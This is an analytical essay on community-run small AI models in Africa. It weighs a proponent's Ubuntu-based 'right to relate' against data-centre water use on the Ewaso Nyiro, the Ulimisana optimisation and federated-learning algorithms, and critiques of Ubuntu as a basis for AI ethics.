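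Much of the money for expansion would still come from abroad. Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly for chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Popa (2026), *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*. Money alone won't be enough. The 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, a Cassava executive says in Tredger (2026), *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a data centre in Kenya costing over $1 billion, but the project ran into trouble over power and policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Africa Confidential later reported that a flagship Kenyan project, probably the same one, had been suspended.

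Hoffman is therefore right about models at the frontier, but "virtually impossible" is too strong for large models in general. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. The full cost was certainly much higher, but this is still a sum that a larger African government could afford.

Egypt's government has produced a partial counterexample. It launched Karnak as the country's national large language model, according to ITIDA (2026), the state's IT industry agency, and Middle East AI News reports that it released a version with 41 billion parameters. However, the ministry's developers made Karnak by retraining foreign open models on Egyptian and Arab material, as MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM* explains. TokenAI, an Egyptian startup, says it built its Horus model from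 scratch, but at 4 billion parameters Horus is closer to a small model than a large one.

Foreign money also pays for more modest language work. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries* that a Kenyan-French programme has €1.9 million for African language models. The World Bank, with Gates Foundation support, is working to bring Malawi's Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*, 2026). MzansiLM shows that South African funders can support a small model. Hoffman's preference for small models therefore reduces the dependence on foreign money, though a community would still need a funder.

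### What to delete

Retiring a model sounds wasteful, but the computing is cheap at this size. MzansiLM's training took four GPUs about 27 hours, or 108 GPU-hours. Manouan and colleagues give a rental price of about $2.20 an hour for a more recent chip, so the final run would cost roughly $240. (Failed experiments and the researchers' time would cost far more.)

The text is much harder to replace. Suppose an isiNdebele-speaking village recorded and transcribed 20 hours of conversation for its model. At 150 words a minute, that would be 180,000 words, more than a fifth as much isiNdebele as there is in MzansiLM's training data. Deleting it along with the model would be a loss to the language.

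Hoffman's comments suggest that she would keep the stories after a model is retired. She says the technology is "our stories and our experiences, not the actual tool", which fits the open-source story collection she has suggested. The hut comparison also supports keeping them, since people can rebuild a hut only because the materials are still there. The students' app is a poor guide because its data were personal and nobody needed them after the exams. A community would probably want to delete personal details, switch off the model and keep the stories and recordings its members had agreed to keep. Hoffman hasn't described who would store them or pay for the storage.

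Retiring a model also makes sense only if the problem it addresses ends. This is true of exams, but floods return, and a village that deleted its warning system after one rainy season would need it again the next year. Retirement also conflicts with open source. Lombard and colleagues have put MzansiLM online for anyone to download, so they could delete their own copy but not everyone else's. A community that wants to be sure it can retire its model has to keep it private.

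Deleting small models would do little to help the Ewaso Nyiro, because they use little power or water. The saving comes from not using a large model. Hoffman says she doesn't know whether large models can be retired.

### Partners, and people who stay away

Hoffman accepts that communities may work with outside partners who value the data as highly as the technology. She compares the arrangement to barter, in which one side brings potatoes and the other has the land. The community has more bargaining power when the model is small, because a small model for one village would be useless without that village's recordings, while a large model would show no noticeable difference. The comparison fits less well after the trade, because a partner can keep a copy of the data. Hoffman wants funding without commercial motives, but she gives no example of a contract or a funder that meets her terms.

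She wants people to discuss such decisions in citizens' assemblies, public meetings where citizens can talk to policymakers and learn how a technology works. A village assembly might decide that it needs AI to send early warnings of climate disasters. She belongs to a group that launched an assembly during Climate Week in New York, and she wants media companies to give these discussions an audience.

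Hoffman's proposal tends to treat a community as if it had one opinion. Ryakitimbo wants elders, local experts and people whom technology has marginalised to be able to veto an AI system, but these people may well disagree. Elders might object to recording a story that younger women want in the model, and giving everyone a veto could mean that nothing gets built. Hoffman doesn't mention choosing participants by lottery, which would help. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often do this so that the group resembles the population.

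A lottery can't make people attend, so it is useful to ask Hoffman's question about who didn't come to the table, and why. She suggests that some stay away because they feel their stories don't matter, and that others refuse to join a system they see as oppressive. Organisers might win over the first group by taking them seriously, but they should probably leave the second alone, even if the model then has less information about them. Some people will also have stayed away because they were working or had no childcare.

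A flood-reporting project in Mavoko, near Nairobi, comes closer than MzansiLM to what Hoffman has in mind. Ryakitimbo writes that an organisation called Digital Rurals combined AI with weather sensors, and that residents checked the flood risks themselves and helped build the local network that carries the alerts. She doesn't report how accurate the warnings were, whether residents had asked for AI, or who chose not to take part.

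## Ubuntu as an ethic for AI and as an algorithm

To judge whether a village's own model does any good, Hoffman would start with how it affects people's relationships. "Ethics are about safeguarding right relationships", she told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, and she includes relationships with the land and the planet. She draws this from Ubuntu, which she calls a form of "relational intelligence". She cites work by engineers at the University of Johannesburg who have tried to turn the same ethic into an algorithm.

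### The right to relate

Hoffman thinks designers should protect the "right to relate", meaning a right to proper relationships with other people, places and the planet. Calling this a right is slightly odd, since Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, describes Ubuntu as more concerned with duties. But a right usually gives someone else a duty to respect it, and Hoffman places much of that duty on ordinary people. Under Ubuntu, she says, "the individual is accountable for how the community is shaped". She expects companies to follow national and global ethical rules, but she doesn't want to leave the problem of bias to programmers, so she thinks users have to act ethically too.

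That is a lot to ask of someone using a large commercial chatbot. A person in Nairobi who asks for a recipe can't tell which data centre handled the request or whose water cooled it. Companies would first have to publish the water use of each site. The duty is more realistic for a small model that a village runs itself, because the people it harms can complain to the neighbours who run it.

Hoffman also thinks chatbots are bad for relationships between people. She says a large language model "mimics dialogue, but it's really a monologue", and that its users are basically talking to themselves. She describes the technology as hyper-individualised, with examples such as an AI companion that listens from someone's pocket and a doll that listens to children's imaginative play. She expects people to become quieter for a while and share less.

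She is right that a chatbot has no stake in the outcome. If two families quarrel over a well, it can tell one family how the other is likely to object, but it won't go thirsty if the first family takes all the water. But the claim that users are talking to themselves goes too far and conflicts with her main argument. If chatbots pass on a Western view of the world, a Kenyan who asks one about a family dispute is hearing other people's opinions, with nobody there to answer for them. This complaint is stronger, and a designer could act on it, for example by having the chatbot ask who else the decision affects and suggest talking to them first.

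Hoffman says Ubuntu also raises the question of what it means to be in right relationship with AI, even though she insists that AI is not a person and has no experience of being human. The two positions are compatible because her idea of a relationship already includes things that aren't people, such as land and rivers.

### The Ewaso Nyiro

Her main example is the Ewaso Nyiro, the river in Samburu country that had shrunk to a stream when she saw it. She attributes this to farms upstream, which is plausible because irrigation often drains rivers in dry places. But the river's level also changes with the seasons, so she couldn't tell from her visit how much of the loss was due to farming. Working that out would take years of flow records, along with figures for rainfall and for the water that farms pump out. She also thinks the river should be about the size of the Hudson or even bigger, which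 is probably an exaggeration for such dry country.

She predicts that companies will next want the water for data centres, but she names no company or site. *FemAI Encounters*, from South Africa's Commission for Gender Equality, cites a UN Environment Programme warning that AI infrastructure may soon use six times as much water as Denmark, but a global total can't show that this river is in danger. Data centres need reliable power and fast connections, so a company would be more likely to build upstream, nearer the towns, than in Samburu country. The Samburu would still lose water, as they have lost it to the farms.

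Suppose a company did build there to run a chatbot, and asked every user to consent to its use of their data. It would not ask a Samburu herder who has never been online, because it has no data about her. If she did use the chatbot and later withdrew her consent, the company could delete her messages and keep pumping water. Consent to data use protects her information but gives her no say over the water she has lost.

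A right to relate would start from the herder's connection to the river. Before choosing a site, the company would have to find out who depends on the water. It would have to consider its own pumping together with the farms', since the total affects the herder. People downstream would need a say early enough to stop the project, and a way to reopen the agreement if the river fell. Hoffman hasn't set out these steps, but they follow from her wish that "the people on the ground get to decide how the land is utilised".

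The river also matters for indigenous knowledge, which Hoffman says can grow only if indigenous people live on indigenous land. If the river dries up and herders move to a town, their children have less reason to learn where to find grazing in a drought. Even if a company recorded the elders beforehand, with everyone's consent, it would still have helped to end the way of life that produced the knowledge.

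Even when only data are at stake, one person's consent may not protect others. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* explains that data about one person can affect other people, and that much of the value comes from combining many people's data. If ten herders share their phones' locations, a company might work out where the whole community grazes its animals, including herders who refused to share theirs. Some scholars therefore propose a data commons, in which a group governs the data.

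Data consent is easy to criticize in the river case because nobody designed it to protect rivers. Kenya already requires permits for taking river water, and a permit system can take account of people downstream, so the right to relate would have to improve on that. The farmers have relationships too, with their land and the families they feed, so Hoffman's principle gives both sides a claim to the water but no way to divide it.

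### Ubuntu as an optimisation algorithm

The notes to Tini's 2026 podcast episode with Hoffman describe the Johannesburg algorithm as one that "optimizes AI for cooperation instead of competition". Tshifhiwa Maumela, Fulufhelo Nelwamondo and Tshilidzi Marwala presented it in *Introducing ulimisana optimization algorithm based on ubuntu philosophy* (2020). Ulimisana, also called letsema, is a southern African practice in which neighbours work together, traditionally on one another's fields. Maumela's doctoral thesis in electrical engineering, *A meta-heuristic optimisation algorithm based on ubuntu philosophy* (2021), is also about the algorithm.

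An optimisation algorithm searches for the inputs that give the best value of some function. If the goal is to minimise x² + y², the best answer is x = 0, y = 0. A candidate solution at (3, 4) scores 25, and a better one at (1, 2) scores 5. A population-based algorithm keeps many candidates at once and uses the positions and scores of some to guide how it moves others. This is useful when the function is too complicated to solve directly.

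In Ulimisana, the candidates belong to a community and follow rules inspired by Bantu proverbs about how people ought to behave. The researchers built these rules into an "Ubuntu Incentive" using mechanism design, a branch of economics that sets rules so that people who respond to incentives produce a good result for the group. In a simplified example, a candidate's own solution earns 8 points and its neighbours' solutions average 4. An incentive that counted both equally would give the candidate 6, so the candidate would gain by helping its neighbours improve.

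Trust between candidates affects how well the group reaches Pareto efficiency, a state in which no member can do better without another doing worse. Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard than Ubuntu, because a village where one man owns all the cattle can be Pareto efficient.

The team tried several mathematical versions of the algorithm on benchmark functions, which are standard test problems for comparing search methods. It solved them and beat other algorithms on some, but on most it came second to particle swarm optimisation. That older method gives each candidate, or particle, a velocity and updates it at every step:

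new velocity = w × old velocity + a × (own best position − current position) + b × (swarm's best position − current position)

The number w sets how far the particle keeps going in the same direction. The numbers a and b, which include some randomness, set how strongly it turns towards the best place it has found and the best place any particle has found. The last term lets each particle use what the others have found, so the winning method was also cooperative, and the comparison can't show whether cooperation beats competition. Second place is respectable for a new algorithm, but it gives engineers little reason to switch to it.

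Drawing on an African source doesn't by itself make the method different, either. Researchers have named optimisation algorithms after camels, cats and cockroaches, and readers can learn little from a name about how a method searches. To find out what the proverbs contribute, the team could remove one rule at a time and see whether the results get worse.

### Devices that test one another's models

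The algorithm's later use in machine learning is closer to Hoffman's concerns. *Population based training and federated learning frameworks for hyperparameter optimisation* (2022) first applies it to hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far a model changes at each step. Several models train on the same data, then the others copy the best one's parameters and continue training with new settings. This worked better than Bayesian optimisation, a common way of choosing settings from the results of earlier trials.

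The second application is federated learning, in which many devices train a model without sending their data to a central server. In the classic version, each device trains on its own data and sends the changes in its model to a server, which averages them. In the Ulimisana version, each device also tests other devices' models on its own data. The results update a "Social Trust Network", which represents how much each device trusts the others.

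Suppose phones in villages A, B and C are learning to recognise urgent flood reports from speech. A and B share a dialect, and C has a different one. Every phone starts with a trust of 0.50 in each of the others. After testing, the new trust is half the old trust plus half the test score. The numbers and the rule are invented for illustration.

| Phone doing the test | Model tested | Reports it got right | Calculation | New trust |
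|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B's | 90% | 0.25 + 0.45 | 0.70 |
| A | C's | 60% | 0.25 + 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B | A's | 90% | 0.25 + 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | C's | 60% | 0.25 + 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | A's | 60% | 0.25 + 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | B's | 50% | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.50 |

If A combined the other two models in proportion to its trust in them, B's would get 56 per cent of the weight (0.70 ÷ 1.25) and C's 44 per cent. The recordings would stay in their own villages, which would suit Hoffman, but a trained model can sometimes reveal parts of its training data.

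The test on C's phone also exposes a failure that A and B would miss, because neither has recordings in C's dialect. The researchers looked for a similar benefit by training each model on data from a single sensitive group. Federated learning with Ulimisana made those models less unfair, and it outperformed classic federated learning overall. Some of the fairness gain may come from combining models trained on different groups, which doesn't require a trust network.

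C's model ends up with the least trust in the example, though it may be the best one for people in village C. With 50 villages like A and one like C, a rule that counted every phone equally would let the majority's dialect dominate. Trust here is only a record of test scores. A community might give C's model extra weight because C floods most often, but somebody would have to add that weight to the rule.

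### Who sets the goal

Unlike people who cooperate, candidate solutions that share information have no interests to give up and can't object to the task. Someone outside the algorithm chooses the function, and the algorithm searches for its best value, whatever the function measures.

Maumela, Nelwamondo and Marwala (2022), in *Portfolio Optimisation Using Ulimisana Optimisation Algorithm*, used the algorithm to divide money between shares. They compared it with particle swarm optimisation and with Grey Wolf Optimisation, which is modelled on wolf packs. The other two algorithms got high Sharpe ratios, a measure of return for the risk taken, but did so by repeatedly breaking the researchers' limits on holdings. Ulimisana stayed within the limits and spread the money more widely, which the team judged better for managing risk. This may be a good result for an investor, but it has little to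 do with whether the companies in the portfolio treat anyone well.

The company on the Ewaso Nyiro could use the same algorithm to plan its cooling. If the plan had to minimise cost and river water was nearly free, the candidates would cooperate to find a plan that used plenty of it. The company could require a minimum river flow, which would limit the search to plans that maintained it. People would still have to set that minimum, and Hoffman would want the herders among them. She would also ask whether anyone needed the data centre, which no optimisation algorithm can answer unless someone includes "build nothing" among the options.

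Marwala, now rector of the United Nations University, is more hopeful. In *From 3,375 Proverbs to 100 New Ones*, Marwala and Mpedi (2026) describe using AI to generate new African proverbs from existing ones, and conclude that African wisdom is "disciplined enough to survive translation into code". One of the new proverbs, "There is no drum that beats itself", sounds convincing. But Marwala and Mpedi also say that proverbs traditionally served as instruction, and a proverb can do that only when people use it to guide or correct one another. The optimisation algorithm has a similar gap, since its rules of conduct come from a community but no community enforces them.

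### Is Ubuntu too vague to use?

Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, doubts that developers can do much with Ubuntu. He doesn't see how they would turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. He considers one list of its principles (solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus) too general. He also criticises a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights for listing Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, when Ubuntu is itself communitarian.

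*Beyond a buzzword* finds a related habit in academic writing on AI. Authors describe a problem such as bias and introduce Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, without showing what it would change. Hoffman does show a change when she discusses the river, where her ethic brings in people whom a data policy would ignore. But her statement that a sustainable African AI system should consider the "social make up of communities" is too vague to show what Ubuntu would change.

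A reasonable reply to Yilma is that "fairness" was once just as vague. Developers can now test for it because researchers proposed exact measures, such as whether a model makes mistakes equally often for men and women, and then debated which to use. Yilma accepts that designers can build values into technology once the values are clear, and he calls for people to do this work for African ethics.

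Mpho Primus, a computational linguist at the University of Johannesburg, describes a framework and a scorecard for governments and other organisations considering an AI project or partnership in *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (2026). Both grew out of a meeting of researchers, artists, technologists and civil society groups, and she was still preparing them for publication in February 2026. The scorecard rates a partnership on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance, and social and economic impact. Primus wants African institutions to use it in negotiations to require foreign companies to train local staff, for instance, or invest in local infrastructure.

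This answers much of the complaint about practicality, because an official can check whether a contract includes training. It is less clear how much of the scorecard depends on Ubuntu, since a government with no interest in African philosophy might choose the same five headings to build up its own industry. The headings also don't rule out the harm Hoffman fears. A data centre on the Ewaso Nyiro could be locally owned, keep its data in Kenya, train hundreds of engineers and still drain the river, unless the people scoring its impact counted its water use.

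Primus accepts that African countries will have to work with global technology companies for now, while building their own models and infrastructure. At a summit in Johannesburg, she said the continent had to choose between consuming technology passively and shaping its own future through local governance centred on Ubuntu (Khosa, 2026, *Africa must build its own AI future*). Such governance would operate on a larger scale than Hoffman's village projects, and a national government could meet this standard while ignoring the Samburu.

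Yilma's objection applies to Hoffman's right to relate, which can't settle the dispute between herders and farmers. It is much weaker against her practical advice, because a village can ask whether it needs AI, who might lose by it and when to switch it off without first agreeing on a definition of Ubuntu. But this also means that people can follow the advice without Ubuntu, as a careful environmental planner might.

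### How African is it, and who speaks for the community?

Yilma's criticism applies directly to Hoffman's description of Ubuntu as a "pan African understanding". He points out that even Ubuntu's supporters in AI ethics trace it to southern Africa, and that accounts of "African ethics" often leave out the north of the continent. He also doubts its influence in South Africa, where the interim constitution after apartheid mentioned Ubuntu but the current one doesn't.

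He also looked for it in the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the five African countries that had published one in English. None mentions Ubuntu. Benin's comes closest, listing concepts that include people, the planet, peace and solidarity. The African Union's 2024 strategy mentions Ubuntu as a value that future ethical guidelines should "respect", but doesn't explain what that would involve.

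This is decent evidence that governments haven't used Ubuntu much, but weaker evidence that they couldn't use it. The sample is small and includes neither Kenya nor South Africa. Technology ministries led most of the drafting, and Yilma suggests that teams with more ethicists might have given ethics more attention. He also cites research that found ideas similar to Ubuntu in Ghana, Rwanda and some languages of Benin. Hoffman could therefore drop the pan-African claim without losing much. A Samburu project could use Samburu ideas about land and obligation, under their own names, which would fit her belief in local knowledge better than an ethic from the other end of the continent.

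Feminist critics ask who defines good relationships inside a community. Modestha Mensah and Aimee van Wynsberghe raised this question in a 2025 paper that Co-Liberative Computing's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South* lists as "Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics". According to *Beyond a buzzword*, they warn that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women on the margins. They also argue that African women bear much of the harm from AI, for example when mines for its materials or dumps for its electronic waste displace women who farm nearby. Counting only emissions and waste leaves out the care work that falls on women when people get sick.

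Mensah and van Wynsberghe want to reinterpret Ubuntu with attention to power relations between men and women, but still use it to criticise companies and governments. They regard damage to nature as a breach of a spiritual order that includes ancestors and future generations. *Beyond a buzzword* finds this forceful but lacking in procedure, which is also the main weakness of Hoffman's right to relate.

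Hoffman is vulnerable to the feminist objection because she describes Ubuntu as "a measure of your good standing in community". If older men decide who is in good standing, a young woman who opposes them risks losing hers. On the Ewaso Nyiro, a company might get the elders' agreement in exchange for jobs that go mostly to men, while women walk further for water. Hoffman's habit of asking who stayed away from the table, and why, is a good start, but the women may be at the table and afraid to disagree. A project could let them meet separately and give their decision equal weight, though some elders would probably see this as a threat to harmony.
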